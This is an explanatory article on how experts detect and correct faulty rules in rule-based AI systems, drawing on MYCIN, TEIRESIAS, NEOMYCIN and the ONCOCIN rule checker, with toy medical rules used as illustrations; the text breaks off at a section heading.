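# How domain experts find and correct errors in rule-based AI systems

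## What a knowledge base is and how it can be wrong

A rule-based AI system is a computer program that reaches conclusions by applying written rules to facts about a case. "Expert system" and "knowledge-based system" are older names for much the same thing. Researchers built the first ones in the 1960s and 1970s, largely for chemistry and medicine, and business uses soon followed. *Expert system verification and validation* (O'Keefe and O'Leary, 1993) lists systems that configured computers for the manufacturer Digital, advised on corporate tax, helped doctors choose chemotherapy and supported commercial loan decisions.

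Unlike neural networks, rule-based systems store their knowledge in statements that a person can read one at a time. A doctor who disagrees with a conclusion can, in principle, find the statement behind it and change it. How easy this is depends on how the system uses its rules and what kind of mistake the statement contains.

### Rules, facts and the inference engine

The stored facts and rules make up the *knowledge base*. A *rule* has the form "if these conditions hold, conclude or do this". *Propositional Definite Clauses*, a section of an AI textbook, writes a rule as h ← a₁ ∧ … ∧ aₘ, which reads "h if a₁ and … and aₘ". A fact is a rule with no conditions. A separate program, the *inference engine*, applies the rules to a case.

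Developers separated knowledge from program code to make the knowledge easier to change. In the earliest version of the chemistry program DENDRAL, the atomic weight of carbon was part of the code, which programmers had to edit whenever a new element or isotope came up. *Knowledge Engineering*, a chapter by the group that built DENDRAL and the medical program MYCIN, reports that changes became much simpler once such facts were in a separate table. MYCIN also kept its rules about infections separate from its code, and a doctor could read them. For example, Rule 200 concludes that an organism is probably a bacteroides if it is an anaerobic, gram-negative rod that was found in the blood and entered the body through the gut.

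Five much simpler rules, for a patient with a cough, are enough to show an engine at work:

1. If the patient has a fever and a cough, conclude a chest infection.
2. If the patient has a chest infection and the X-ray shows a shadow, conclude pneumonia.
3. If the patient has pneumonia, give amoxicillin (an antibiotic of the penicillin family).
4. If the patient once had a rash after taking penicillin, conclude a penicillin allergy.
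5. If the patient has a penicillin allergy, withhold amoxicillin.

A woman comes in with a fever, a cough and a shadow on her X-ray. *Forward chaining* starts from these three facts. Both conditions of Rule 1 are met, so the engine adds "chest infection" to the list of facts. The conditions of Rule 2 are now met, so it adds "pneumonia", and Rule 3 then adds "give amoxicillin". Nobody has recorded a rash, so no further rule applies and the engine stops.

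*Backward chaining* starts from a possible conclusion, in this case that she should get amoxicillin. Rule 3 has that conclusion, so the engine checks whether she has pneumonia, as the rule requires. Rule 2 requires a chest infection and a shadow for pneumonia, and Rule 1 requires fever and cough for a chest infection. Fever, cough and shadow are all recorded, so the engine concludes that she should get amoxicillin. It doesn't use Rules 4 and 5, because neither has "give amoxicillin" as its conclusion.

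A *trace* is the record of such a run. A trace of the forward run would show that Rule 1 fired (applied) on fever and cough, Rule 2 on infection and shadow, and Rule 3 on pneumonia. It would also show that Rule 4 failed because no rash was recorded.

*Propositional Definite Clauses* proves that forward chaining is sound for rules as simple as these, meaning that whatever the engine derives follows from the knowledge base. If a conclusion is wrong, some rule or fact must be false, so the expert can look for the error there and not in the engine. The system answers "no" when the knowledge base holds no proof of a "yes", so if a doctor asks whether this woman has a penicillin allergy, it will answer "no" even though she may well have one.

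### Where errors come from

Most rules involve two people. The *domain expert* knows the subject but need not know how to program. The *knowledge engineer* turns the expert's knowledge into rules that the system can run. *Computational Intelligence* (Poole, Mackworth and Goebel, 1998) separates these roles sharply. Its domain experts know nothing about how the system works, and its knowledge engineers design, build and debug the knowledge base in consultation with them.

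In the MYCIN project, the expert and the engineer corrected rules in a repeated cycle. The expert told the engineer which rule to add or change. The engineer made the change and ran a *regression test*, rerunning old cases to see whether anything else had changed. The two discussed any old case that had gone wrong, and then the expert tried new cases until another problem turned up. The group came to see the slowness of this cycle as one of the main obstacles to building an expert system.

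Errors can enter at each stage of building a knowledge base. *Completeness and Consistency in a Rule-Based System* (Suwa, Scott and Shortliffe, 1982) begins with the expert, whose own knowledge may be incomplete, inconsistent or partly wrong. Errors can also arise in translating correct knowledge into rules, typically when an expert who does not understand computers works with an engineer who does not know the subject. These misunderstandings often go unnoticed until the system gives a wrong answer. Typing mistakes are also common.

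A rule can also become wrong without anyone changing it. If bacteria become resistant to a drug, or a hospital changes its drug list, a rule that was right when the expert dictated it may start to produce poor advice.

### The kinds of flaw

If a man has a fever and a cough from bronchitis, and his X-ray shows a shadow from an old scar, a system using rules 1, 2 and 3 will diagnose pneumonia and write a prescription. This diagnosis is a *false conclusion*, and nobody could detect it from the form of the rules alone. The error is in rule 2, which is untrue because it should require a new shadow.

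The next patient is an eighty-five-year-old with pneumonia who has a cough and a new shadow but no fever, as often happens at that age. Rule 1 cannot fire, so the engine never reaches "chest infection" or anything that follows from it, because the knowledge base lacks a rule for this case. A typing error can have the same effect. If someone misspells "pneumonia" in Rule 2, Rule 3 will never fire for any patient, and there may be no error message.

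Other flaws can be found by examining the rules alone, without testing them on a patient's case. Preece, Shinghal and Batarekh (1992), in *Principles and practice in verifying rule-based systems*, define four such anomalies in formal logic: redundancy, ambivalence (their word for conflict), circularity and deficiency (their word for missing knowledge).

A rule is *redundant* if deleting it would never change the final conclusions, whatever the input. Suppose someone adds "if the patient has a fever, a cough and a shadow on the X-ray, conclude pneumonia". Rules 1 and 2 already lead to that conclusion, so the added rule does no harm until an expert corrects Rule 2 to require a new shadow. The added rule still accepts any shadow, so the man with the scar still gets amoxicillin, and the expert doesn't know why the correction had no effect. Suwa and colleagues point out that redundant rules also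 make systems that add up weights of evidence count the same evidence twice.

One rule can *cover* another, which the literature calls subsumption. For example, Rule 1 covers the rule "if the patient is over 65 and has a fever, a cough and new confusion, conclude a chest infection". Rule 1 fires whenever this rule does, so this rule adds nothing. But whoever wrote it presumably had a reason. Perhaps the expert was thinking of old people who have pneumonia without a fever, and included "fever" out of habit. Without that word, the rule would no longer be redundant and would close a real gap. Preece and colleagues make the general point that an anomaly is a symptom, and that a redundant rule may be a sign of missing knowledge. Covered rules can also be deliberate, since some systems try a specific rule first and fall back on the general one as a default.

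*Circularity* can arise from a true statement. Every pneumonia is a chest infection, so an expert might reasonably add the rule "if the patient has pneumonia, conclude a chest infection". When the engine uses backward chaining to check whether the eighty-five-year-old has pneumonia, it tries Rule 2, which requires a chest infection. Rule 1 fails because the patient has no fever, so the engine tries the new rule, which requires pneumonia and leads back to Rule 2. Unless the engine checks for repeated questions, it never stops. Forward chaining avoids this loop because it adds each conclusion at most once.

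The remaining problem is *conflict*, where two rules apply in the same situation and give incompatible results. A patient with pneumonia who once had a rash after penicillin triggers both Rule 3 and Rule 5, so the system concludes that the doctor should both give and withhold amoxicillin. Suwa and colleagues hold that conflict, unlike redundancy or subsumption, is always a true error. O'Keefe and O'Leary are slightly more lenient because some software tools deliberately allow conflicting rules to offer several conclusions, though that would be inappropriate for a drug allergy.

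### What a contradiction does

In classical logic, a contradiction about amoxicillin would make every statement provable. Suppose both "give amoxicillin" and "do not give amoxicillin" hold. From the first it follows that "give amoxicillin, or the patient's leg is broken", because an "or" statement is true as soon as one part is. But the second statement rules out giving amoxicillin, so the other part must be true, and the leg is broken. The same argument works for any other statement. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Paraconsistent Logic* (1996) traces it to William of Soissons in the twelfth century and calls a logic that permits it "explosive". Paraconsistent logics block it. They are useful in computing because data-entry mistakes and multiple sources often leave contradictions in a database, and no general method can guarantee to remove them all.

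Most rule engines never reach the broken-leg conclusion. Simple rules like those above contain no "or" and no "not", and the engine's only reasoning step is to add a rule's conclusion when all its conditions hold. But this also means that the engine treats "give amoxicillin" and "withhold amoxicillin" as unrelated labels. Someone has to declare that they exclude each other, and Preece and colleagues assign this job to the domain experts.

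Without such a declaration, the outcome may depend on which rule runs first. This is a particular danger in a *production system*, a system whose rules trigger actions one at a time. CLIPS, a programming tool for building such systems, picks one applicable rule, carries out its actions and then picks another, and each action can change which rules apply. According to *Conflict Resolution Strategies*, a section of the CLIPS manual, rules with a higher priority run first. Among rules of equal priority, the default strategy is to run the one that became applicable most recently.

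For the patient with the rash, this means that the order of typing matters. Suppose a nurse enters all the facts before the engine runs. If she enters the rash last, Rule 4 runs first, followed immediately by Rule 5, and the first conclusion about the drug is to withhold it. If she enters the rash first, Rules 1, 2 and 3 run before Rule 4, and the first conclusion is to give it. A program that acts on the first conclusion would treat the same patient in opposite ways. When a single fact makes several rules applicable together, those rules run in an arbitrary order, and according to the manual, programmers should not depend on it.

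Backward chaining can hide the conflict completely. When the query is whether to give amoxicillin, the engine works through Rules 3, 2 and 1 and returns yes without checking the rash.

Fixing the order of the rules only partly solves the problem. DMN, a standard for decision tables in business software, allows tables in which the first matching row determines the result. Red Hat, whose Drools software runs DMN tables, repeats the warning that such tables are poor practice because their meaning depends on row order and their logic is hard to see as a whole. Wijngaard reported to the standard's maintainers, in *First (and priority) hit policy are unpredictable with partial input*, that these tables can also fail when information arrives in stages. Even with the allergy row at the top, the table will still recommend amoxicillin if nobody has entered the patient's drug history yet.

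The better repair is to treat the allergy as an *exception*, as the expert intended. An exception is a rule that replaces a more general conclusion in a narrower set of cases. Rule 3 would then apply only to patients with no penicillin allergy. However, the knowledge base has no rule for a substitute, so a patient with pneumonia and a penicillin allergy would now get no antibiotic.

### Verification and validation

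*Verification* means checking whether the rules are well formed, consistent and complete as a piece of software, while *validation* means checking whether they are right about the world and serve their users. O'Keefe and O'Leary quote a common summary of the difference, in which verification is "building the system right" and validation is "building the right system".

The five rules show why a knowledge base needs both. Rule 2 wrongly diagnoses an old scar as pneumonia, yet it would pass any check for conflict, redundancy or circularity. A circularity check would, however, flag the true statement that pneumonia is a chest infection. O'Keefe and O'Leary treat the search for anomalies as a rule of thumb because some anomalies are intentional and some errors produce no anomaly.

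Validation is usually harder. A compiler, which translates code for a machine, has a bug if there is a legal instruction it can't handle. An expert system is harder to judge because it is also a model of human judgment, and no model is perfect. It may be good enough for one purpose but not another. These rules, for example, might be good enough for adults but not for infants. Judging tax advice takes a tax expert, and even an expert would find it hard to measure the difference between good advice and slightly worse advice. Test cases help, but Suwa and colleagues doubt that even hundreds of them can show that a knowledge base has no errors.

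### Asking only what is true

When a test case fails, the expert can often find the fault without learning how the engine works. *Knowledge-Level Debugging*, from the same textbook as *Propositional Definite Clauses*, describes a procedure in which the expert answers only questions about the subject.

To trace a false conclusion, the procedure takes the rule that produced it and asks whether each of the rule's conditions is true. If one is false, the procedure moves to the rule that produced that condition and repeats the question. If all are true, the rule is wrong, because it drew a false conclusion from true conditions. For the man with the scar, the false conclusion is that he should be given amoxicillin, which came from Rule 3. The procedure asks whether he has pneumonia, and he does not. Rule 2 produced that condition, so the procedure asks whether he has a chest infection and whether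 there is a shadow on the X-ray. Both are true, so Rule 2 is wrong. Any doctor on the ward could answer these three questions.

The same method applies to the patient with the rash. She has pneumonia, and amoxicillin is wrong for her too, so Rule 3 is false as it stands, whichever rule ran first.

When the system misses a conclusion, there is no chain of rules to trace back, so the procedure looks for a rule that should have worked. The eighty-five-year-old has pneumonia, but the system cannot prove it. Both conditions of Rule 2 are true of her, but the system can prove only one of them. It cannot prove "chest infection" because its only rule for that requires a fever, which she does not have. The procedure therefore locates the gap at "chest infection", and the expert has to supply the missing rule.

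All this assumes that the expert can answer the questions, but two doctors sometimes disagree about whether a patient with a cough has a chest infection. The MYCIN group also found that an expert sometimes had to understand how a rule would be used before writing it, although the group had expected experts to write rules without learning how the program ordered its reasoning or combined its degrees of certainty. True-or-false questions are also a poor fit for a rule whose only fault is its weight, such as 0.9 when it should be 0.6.

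### Answering for a decision

Doctors are legally responsible for the treatment they give, even when a program suggested the diagnosis, and *Knowledge-Level Debugging* gives this as a reason why a system must be able to justify its answers. Holding someone to account for a decision requires a rule that the people concerned can read, a trace showing which rules produced the decision and from which facts, and a named person with the power to change the rule. Without the trace, a doctor who can read the rules still cannot tell which one produced the decision. Without a named person responsible for the rule, a doctor who finds an error may have no one to report it to.

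Arden Syntax is a standard format for writing medical rules as small modules, each of which makes a single decision. HL7's *Arden Syntax 2.8* (2011) requires every module to name its author, its institution and a specialist. According to Medexter's *Arden Syntax overview*, the specialist supervises the medical content, and another field marks the module as in production, in research, in testing or expired. Hospitals can use this field to retire outdated rules. The standard is still in use, and HL7 issued a third edition in December 2023.

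The person named in a rule's field may not be able to edit the rule. The designers of Arden Syntax chose a plain style so that clinicians could write and check modules themselves. Jenders et al. report that, over time, knowledge engineers and programmers came to write most of the modules, working from what clinicians told them. A specialist who spots a mistake in such a module may well need a programmer to correct it.

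## TEIRESIAS: tracing a wrong diagnosis to a missing rule

A group at Stanford University built MYCIN in the 1970s to advise doctors on treating serious infections, first bacteria in the blood and later meningitis, an infection of the membranes around the brain and spinal cord. A doctor answered questions about a patient at a terminal, and the program listed the organisms that had probably caused the infection and recommended drugs. Treatment often has to begin before the laboratory has identified the organism, so the rules had to work with partial evidence. Each conclusion carried a *certainty factor*, a number from −1 (certainly false) to 1 (certainly true). MYCIN used backward chaining and tried every rule that bore on a question, because several weak pieces of evidence could add up.

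Randall Davis, a computer scientist in the group, wrote a second program, TEIRESIAS, to take over part of the knowledge engineer's job. It helps a domain expert find out why MYCIN gave a wrong answer, then lets the expert enter the correction in English. Davis (1979), in *Interactive Transfer of Expertise*, argues that a mistake is a good occasion for collecting knowledge. Doctors find it hard to answer "What should I know about the patient?" but much easier to look at one wrong answer, with the facts and rules behind it, and say what knowledge the program lacked, even though they may never have put that knowledge into words before.

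### The session

The published session dates from 18 December 1975. MYCIN lists *E. coli* and *Pseudomonas aeruginosa* as the probable organisms in a patient's bloodstream infection. The expert says that *Pseudomonas* is wrong and that the list is missing *Klebsiella pneumoniae* and a type of *Proteus*.

TEIRESIAS lets him choose between finding the fault himself, following the program's guidance and leaving the problem for later. If he leaves it, the program sends the case number and the list of errors to a file that programmers check. He chooses guidance, and TEIRESIAS starts with the organism that should not be there. Its trace of the consultation shows that *Pseudomonas* came from Rule 184, which has four conditions:

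- the organism's category (its family) is unknown;
- it is gram-negative, a result of a standard staining test;
- it is rod-shaped;
- it is facultative, meaning that it can grow with or without oxygen.

If all four conditions hold, the rule gives weak evidence (0.3) for *Pseudomonas*. The expert answers that the rule is correct but should not have applied to this patient. The first condition should have been false, because MYCIN should have been able to work out the category. He says the category is Enterobacteriaceae, a family that includes *E. coli*, *Klebsiella* and *Proteus* but not *Pseudomonas*.

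TEIRESIAS now displays the two rules that could have concluded Enterobacteriaceae, with a star beside the condition that failed in each. Rule 116 is for meningitis in infants up to about two months old and applies only when the gram stain result is unknown, but here it was known. Rule 50 is for facultative gram-negative rods, which fits this organism, but it applies only when the patient caught the infection in hospital, and this patient did not. The expert says that both rules are correct and that neither should have fired. The only remaining explanation is a missing rule, so TEIRESIAS prompts him for one that would classify this organism as Enterobacteriaceae.

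*Knowledge Acquisition I* (1980), Davis's longer account of the same session, explains the reasoning behind these questions. If MYCIN reaches a wrong value, either a rule that fired has a wrong conclusion, a rule fired that should not have, a rule that should have fired did not, or a rule is missing. The expert's answers eliminate these possibilities one at a time.

The method resembles the true-or-false questions for the patients with a cough, but in that case a missing rule could only leave the system without an answer. Rule 184 has a condition that is true when MYCIN has *failed* to conclude something. A gap in one part of the knowledge base therefore produced a false conclusion in another, although every rule involved was correct.

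The expert types two conditions for the new rule, Rule 383: the infection is primary bacteremia (the type of bloodstream infection that MYCIN had diagnosed), and the site of the culture is one of the sterile sites, where bacteria do not normally live. He gives the conclusion a certainty of 0.8. TEIRESIAS matches single words with the phrases attached to MYCIN's vocabulary, without analyzing grammar, and at first it turns his two lines into four conditions. One of them, derived from the word "infection", is that the patient caught the infection in hospital. With that condition, the new rule would have failed for this patient just as Rule 50 did.

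The expert rejects this version. The program allows each word only one meaning, so when it offers its next most likely reading of the first line, it also proposes to delete the hospital condition. The expert then deletes a condition by mistake, restores it, deletes the right one, and approves an English version of the rule that the program has translated back from its own code. Davis admits that an expert needs some familiarity with the program's typical misreadings to edit a rule efficiently.

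### How the program questions a new rule

Before accepting the rule, TEIRESIAS compares it with a *rule model*, a statistical summary of existing rules that reach the same kind of conclusion. It builds each model automatically from two or more rules and recomputes it whenever someone changes the knowledge base. The model it uses here summarizes six rules that assign an organism to a category.

A model lists the features that appear in the conditions of at least 30% of its rules. It also links one feature to another if at least 80% of the rules that mention the first also mention the second. Each entry's strength is the sum of the certainty factors of the rules behind it. Davis had some evidence that these groups were more than an artifact of the program. He gave three clinicians the full set of about 300 rules and asked each to group similar ones by whatever criteria they liked. Apart from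 some finer subdivisions, they chose the same groups, and they disagreed substantially about only six rules.

The expert's rule includes the site of the culture and the infection. TEIRESIAS shows him that most rules about an organism's category that include these also include the portal of entry, which is where the organism got into the body. It offers to add this condition, and he agrees. It proposes the gastrointestinal tract, based on what he entered during the consultation, and he accepts. It then shows him that most of these rules also draw a conclusion about the organism's identity, but he declines to add one.

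The suggestion about the portal of entry has little support. Its strength is 1.23, and the only certainty factors in the model that add up to it are 0.33 for Rule 116 and 0.90 for Rule 95. "Most rules" therefore meant at most two rules, and Rule 116, as TEIRESIAS had displayed it earlier in the session, has no condition about the portal of entry. The added condition also narrows the new rule, Rule 383, which will not apply if the next patient has the same infection but the organism entered by another route. Unless some other rule supplies the category, Rule 184 will then suggest *Pseudomonas* again.

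Davis concedes that the right condition might be more general than the one the program proposed. He adds that the models are useful only if the existing rules are correct and typical of the rules still to come. If they are not, the program may "continue stubbornly down the wrong path".

An expert can also use the models to look for gaps in the rules. On request, TEIRESIAS lists the topics with the weakest models, such as the bacterium enterococcus, for which it had only two rules. But a topic without any rules has no model, so the program never lists the largest gaps.

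Once the expert is satisfied with Rule 383, TEIRESIAS checks whether it could repair the fault. The rule must conclude Enterobacteriaceae, and none of its conditions may be false for this patient. If the expert had mistakenly typed "not one of the sterile sites", the program would have reported that the rule could not repair the fault.

TEIRESIAS then reruns the consultation with the saved answers, and the new rule, Rule 383, corrects all three errors. It supplies the category, so Rule 184 no longer fires and *Pseudomonas* disappears from the diagnosis. Rule 84, which needs a known category and had failed the first time, now fires and adds *Klebsiella* and *Proteus*.

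### The record behind a rule

TEIRESIAS also prompts the expert to explain why he added the rule, and stores his answer with his name, the date and the case. Anyone who later types "INFO 383" can see that Dr. Davis wrote the rule on 18 December 1975 for patient 281, because MYCIN had failed to conclude a category and Rule 184 had then given a wrong identity. Davis added this feature because the project's experts had sometimes been astonished by an old rule that seemed to make little sense, and wondered why anyone had written it.

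The record also helps hold someone accountable. If Rule 383 turns up in the trace of a bad decision, a reviewer can use the record to find a person who can defend or withdraw the rule, and a patient's case on which to test it again. New rules don't reach other users immediately because, according to *Knowledge Acquisition I*, TEIRESIAS stores each expert's changes in a personal file, and the shared knowledge base changes permanently only after the experts agree.

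The record for Rule 383 names Davis as the author of the whole rule, although the program proposed the condition about the portal of entry. The reason he gave describes the error in MYCIN that the rule fixed, but doesn't give a medical justification. A doctor who later doubts the rule won't learn from the record why an organism that enters through the gut and turns up at a sterile site is likely to belong to the Enterobacteriaceae.

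### Limits of the demonstration

Davis says openly that he created the fault for the session. He deleted an existing rule and all references to it, then used the session to restore it, so he knew in advance that a single rule would repair the damage. He chose the rule that would demonstrate the most features of TEIRESIAS. He suggests that adding one rule at a time suits the later stages of building a knowledge base. Early on, when whole areas of a subject are missing, experts need to work on larger groups of rules. The program also addresses its user as "Dr. Davis", so the developer seems to have played the expert. The session shows that the procedure can work, but not that a doctor with no knowledge of the program could carry it out.

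TEIRESIAS reran only the case that had gone wrong, which is much less than a regression test. Suppose another patient has the same kind of infection, with the same site and portal of entry, but does have *Pseudomonas*. Before the change, Rule 184 would have suggested it. Now Rule 383 assigns the organism to the Enterobacteriaceae, Rule 184 does not fire, and MYCIN may miss the *Pseudomonas* unless another rule identifies it. Only rerunning other cases could reveal this error, so later systems for pathologists stored a test case with every rule. ONCOCIN, the Stanford group's cancer program, got a checker that compared rules with one another without using any cases.

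Davis calls the effect of a new rule on the rest of the knowledge base a "rather vast problem". Certainty factors make it worse because they blur what counts as a conflict. In one of his examples, an organism's category is evidence, with a certainty of 0.4, that it is organism A, which definitely does not have a certain oxygen requirement. Another rule concludes directly from the category, with a certainty of 0.2, that the organism does have that requirement. The category is now evidence both for and against the same conclusion, which can be reasonable if every other member of the category has the requirement. But if both certainties rose to 1, the rules would contradict each other. They become inconsistent at some point as the certainties increase, and Davis had no method for finding that point.

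The procedure also assumes that the inference engine is correct. If an expert rejects the answer but insists that every rule is right, that each fired when it should have, and that none is missing, TEIRESIAS reports that it cannot help and leaves a note for the programmers. It does not look for errors when the diagnosis is correct, although Davis acknowledges that two errors may cancel each other out.

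### What a displayed rule leaves out

William Clancey, another member of the MYCIN project, found a different weakness when he tried to teach medical students from the same rules. His tutoring program, GUIDON, could show a rule and how it had contributed to a conclusion. But students also needed to know why the rule was true and why MYCIN tried it when it did. Clancey reports in *The Epistemology of A Rule-Based Expert System* (1981) that the knowledge base contained neither explanation.

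One of his examples is a rule against prescribing the antibiotic tetracycline to children under eight. The drug binds to growing bones and teeth and permanently discolors the teeth, but the rule contains only the age and the drug. A later review, *From GUIDON to NEOMYCIN and HERACLES in Twenty Short Lessons* (Clancey, 1986), explains that a doctor needs to know the reason to judge when to break the rule, because the rule alone doesn't show whether the drug would stain the child's teeth or kill the child. If tetracycline is the only drug available for a dangerous infection, a doctor who knows the reason can accept stained teeth to save the child's life.

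The purpose of a condition can be just as hard to see. MYCIN has a rule that an alcoholic over 17 with bacterial meningitis may have a pneumococcus infection. The alcoholism is the medical evidence. The age condition keeps the program from asking whether a child is an alcoholic, and other conditions make the engine settle broad questions, such as whether the patient has meningitis at all, before narrow ones. All the conditions look alike in the displayed rule. An expert could reasonably delete the age condition because age has nothing to do with pneumococcus, but MYCIN would then start asking whether young children are alcoholics. The first condition of Rule 184 may be similar. It seems to make the rule a fallback for organisms that MYCIN cannot classify, though the rule doesn't include that explanation.

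GUIDON sometimes misled students for this reason. One student suggested that a patient had meningococcus and gave the patient's age, 34, as evidence. GUIDON replied that the age was not evidence for meningococcus, although MYCIN had a rule linking that organism with ages 15 to 55. The rule had other conditions that MYCIN had not yet settled, and GUIDON could not tell which condition was medically important.

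Clancey concludes that MYCIN's rules are difficult for anyone but their original authors to modify. He needed many hours with those authors to untangle them. This is a serious objection to the idea that any doctor who can read a rule can correct it. The remedy also has drawbacks. Physicians often could not explain why a rule they followed was correct, and Clancey warns that having to classify every piece of knowledge creates extra work for the expert. He also thinks the simple, uniform format may have contributed to MYCIN's success, because it let the group build and test the program quickly.

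His answer was NEOMYCIN, a reworked version of MYCIN that separates the method of diagnosis from the medical facts. The facts include a classification of diseases, with labels for relations such as "cause" and "subtype". The rules for the method contain no medical terms, as in "If there are unusual causes, then pursue them." When the program's current hypothesis is bacterial meningitis, it looks up the organisms labeled "unusual causes" and considers each in turn. A doctor who asks why the program needs a piece of information can therefore learn which step of the diagnosis it is on.

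NEOMYCIN dealt with only part of the criticism. Clancey focused on the strategy of diagnosis and the classification of diseases, and wanted to avoid what he called the "bottomless pit" of medical justifications. In 1981 neither NEOMYCIN nor any of the other systems he compared stored the scientific reasons behind its rules, so a doctor who doubted the ban on tetracycline would still have had to look elsewhere for the reason.

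### How far the specialists agreed

Experts who correct a system need some idea of the right answer, and they often disagree about which antibiotics to choose. The MYCIN group twice asked infectious disease specialists to judge the program's advice on bloodstream infections. *The Problem of Evaluation* reports that the specialists approved of about 75% of the advice both times, although the group had refined the rules considerably in between. The specialists knew they were judging a computer and may have been stricter as a result. The group also did not know what score a human specialist would have received.

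*An Evaluation of MYCIN's Advice* (Yu, Fagan and colleagues, 1979) describes a third study, designed to answer both points. A physician who did not know MYCIN's methods or its meningitis rules picked ten difficult cases of meningitis from the records of a county hospital. MYCIN, five Stanford specialists, a research fellow, a resident and a medical student each prescribed treatment from the same written summaries. The researchers added the treatment each patient had actually received, making ten prescriptions per case. Eight specialists from other institutions then rated each of the 100 prescriptions as equivalent to their own choice, an acceptable alternative or unacceptable. They did not know who had written each prescription, or that one of the prescribers was a computer program.

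| Prescriber | Ratings of "equivalent" or "acceptable" (of 80) | Cases acceptable to a majority of evaluators (of 10) | Cases in which the drugs missed a treatable organism |
|---|---|---|---|
| MYCIN | 52 (65%) | 7 | 0 |
| Specialist 1 | 50 (62.5%) | 5 | 1 |
| Specialist 2 | 48 (60%) | 5 | 1 |
| Research fellow | 48 (60%) | 5 | 1 |
| Specialist 3 | 46 (57.5%) | 4 | 0 |
| Treatment actually given | 46 (57.5%) | 7 | 0 |
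| Specialist 4 | 44 (55%) | 5 | 0 |
| Resident | 36 (45%) | 3 | 1 |
| Specialist 5 | 34 (42.5%) | 3 | 0 |
| Medical student | 24 (30%) | 1 | 3 |

MYCIN received the highest score, only two ratings ahead of the best specialist. The differences among the ten prescribers were statistically significant overall (p < 0.01), but this does not establish that MYCIN was better than any particular specialist. The study does make it hard to argue that MYCIN was clearly worse. MYCIN's prescriptions covered the organism in all ten cases. The treatment the patients had actually received did too, but the hospital's doctors had often used more drugs than necessary.

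The human specialists' scores are more relevant to the prospects for expert review. The evaluators rejected more than a third of even the best-rated specialist's prescriptions. In one case MYCIN prescribed penicillin alone, and so did four of the eight evaluators. The other four added a second drug, chloramphenicol, and rated MYCIN's choice unacceptable. If one of those four had been correcting MYCIN, he might have changed a rule that half the evaluators would have kept.

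Yu and colleagues expect specialists to agree more often about routine cases. They chose these ten cases to be difficult and varied, and in six of them no organism was visible in the spinal fluid under the microscope. The sample was also small. The evaluators judged only the choice of drugs and did not see the rules, so the study provides no evidence on whether specialists would agree about how to correct a rule.

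Whichever expert is using TEIRESIAS makes the final decision. The personal files keep one doctor's preferences from affecting everyone else, and the author's name on each rule would let users run MYCIN with only Dr. Jones's rules or only Dr. Smith's. Neither feature helps the group decide which doctor is right, a problem that *Knowledge Acquisition I* leaves for later work.

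## ONCOCIN: checking cancer treatment rules for conflicts and gaps

The Stanford group wrote a rule checker for its cancer program, ONCOCIN. Unlike TEIRESIAS, which could only start from a patient whose diagnosis had gone wrong, the checker needed no patient cases, and the group could run it before the inference engine was ready.

ONCOCIN advised doctors at Stanford's cancer clinic on patients in clinical trials. Each trial has a protocol, a document that sets out the drugs, doses, tests and visits. *An Expert System for Oncology Protocol Management* (Shortliffe, Scott and colleagues) reports that a protocol often ran to 40 to 60 pages and that a major cancer center might use 30 to 60 protocols. Busy doctors often relied on memory, and some patients got too much or too little of a drug as a result. ONCOCIN worked out a recommendation from the protocol. The doctor could approve or change it,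 and the system kept any changes for later review.

Unlike MYCIN's builders, the group had written protocols that contained much of the knowledge it needed. But no protocol covers every treatment problem, so even rules that followed the protocols faithfully could have gaps.

### From rules to a table

*An Approach to Verifying Completeness and Consistency in a Rule-Based Expert System* (Suwa, Scott and Shortliffe, 1982) describes the checker. Each ONCOCIN rule sets one value, such as the current dose of a drug, and names the context in which it applies, such as a particular drug combination. The checker groups rules that set the same value in the same context and examines each group separately.

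For each group, the checker collects every condition used in the rules and lists all combinations of their values. Beside each combination, it shows which rules would succeed and what they would conclude. Conflicts and redundant or covered rules appear where more than one rule succeeds for the same combination, and a combination for which no rule succeeds may indicate a missing rule.

This worked because ONCOCIN had no certainty factors. Every condition had one definite value, so each patient matched exactly one combination of values. In MYCIN, a fact could be partly established, so the combinations could have overlapped.

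### The dose of cytoxan

The published example concerns cytoxan, one of the drugs in a chemotherapy combination called CVP. Someone had just added one rule and deleted another, and wanted to know whether the changes had introduced errors. Seven rules set the dose, using three conditions:

- whether the patient's blood counts are good enough to avoid a dose reduction;
- the number of the chemotherapy cycle;
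- the number of cycles since significant radiation treatment.

The only cycle number in the rules is 1, so the checker treats all other numbers as a single value, "other". Three conditions with two values each give eight combinations. Doses are in milligrams per square meter of body surface.

| Combination | Counts good enough? | First chemotherapy cycle? | First cycle after radiation? | Rules and doses | Warning |
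|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| C1 | Yes | Yes | Yes | Rule 80: 250. Rule 76 (default): previous dose plus 50 | None |
| C2 | No | Yes | Yes | Rules 667 and 67: 250, reduced for low counts | Redundancy |
| C3 | Yes | Yes | No | Rule 76 (default): previous dose plus 50 | None |
| C4 | No | Yes | No | No rule | Missing rule |
| C5 | Yes | No | Yes | Rule 82: 250 or the previous dose, whichever is lower. Rule 76 (default): previous dose plus 50 | None |
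| C6 | No | No | Yes | Rule 600: 250 or the previous dose, whichever is lower. Rule 69: the same, reduced for low counts | Conflict |
| C7 | Yes | No | No | Rule 76 (default): previous dose plus 50 | None |
| C8 | No | No | No | No rule | Missing rule |

The conflict in C6 could harm a patient. Suppose the previous dose was 200 and the blood counts call for half the usual amount. Rule 600 gives 200 and Rule 69 gives 100. ONCOCIN stops trying rules once one has set the dose, so the patient gets the dose from whichever rule is tried first. Rule 600 looks like the faulty one, because it applies to patients with low counts but gives the same dose that Rule 82 gives patients with good counts. The checker only reports that the two rules conflict, so an oncologist has to decide which is wrong.

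The redundancy in C2 does no harm until someone changes only one of the two rules, which would turn it into a conflict.

This table has no covered rule. If Rule 600 had no condition about blood counts, it would give its dose in both C5 and C6. It would then cover Rule 82, which gives the same dose only in C5.

Rules 80 and 76 also give different doses for the same patient in C1, but the checker reports no conflict. ONCOCIN first tries *initial* rules, which set a value by definition, then *normal* rules, and finally *default* rules if nothing else has succeeded. Rule 76 is a default rule whose only condition is that the counts are good enough, so it could apply in C1, C3, C5 and C7. Rules 80 and 82 are normal rules, so they set the dose in C1 and C5 before ONCOCIN reaches Rule 76. The checker can recognize them as exceptions to Rule 76 because that rule's author labeled it a default.

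For C4, the checker drafts the missing rule in English. The draft states the three conditions and ends "Conclude that the current attenuated dose is . . .", and the expert fills in the dose. The gaps at C4 and C8 may have had the same cause. Shortliffe and colleagues print a Rule 78, a default for all drugs that reduces the previous dose when the blood counts warrant it. That rule would fill both gaps, but it isn't among the seven in the table. It may be the rule that someone had just deleted, though Suwa and colleagues don't say which rule that was.

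### Which warnings are errors

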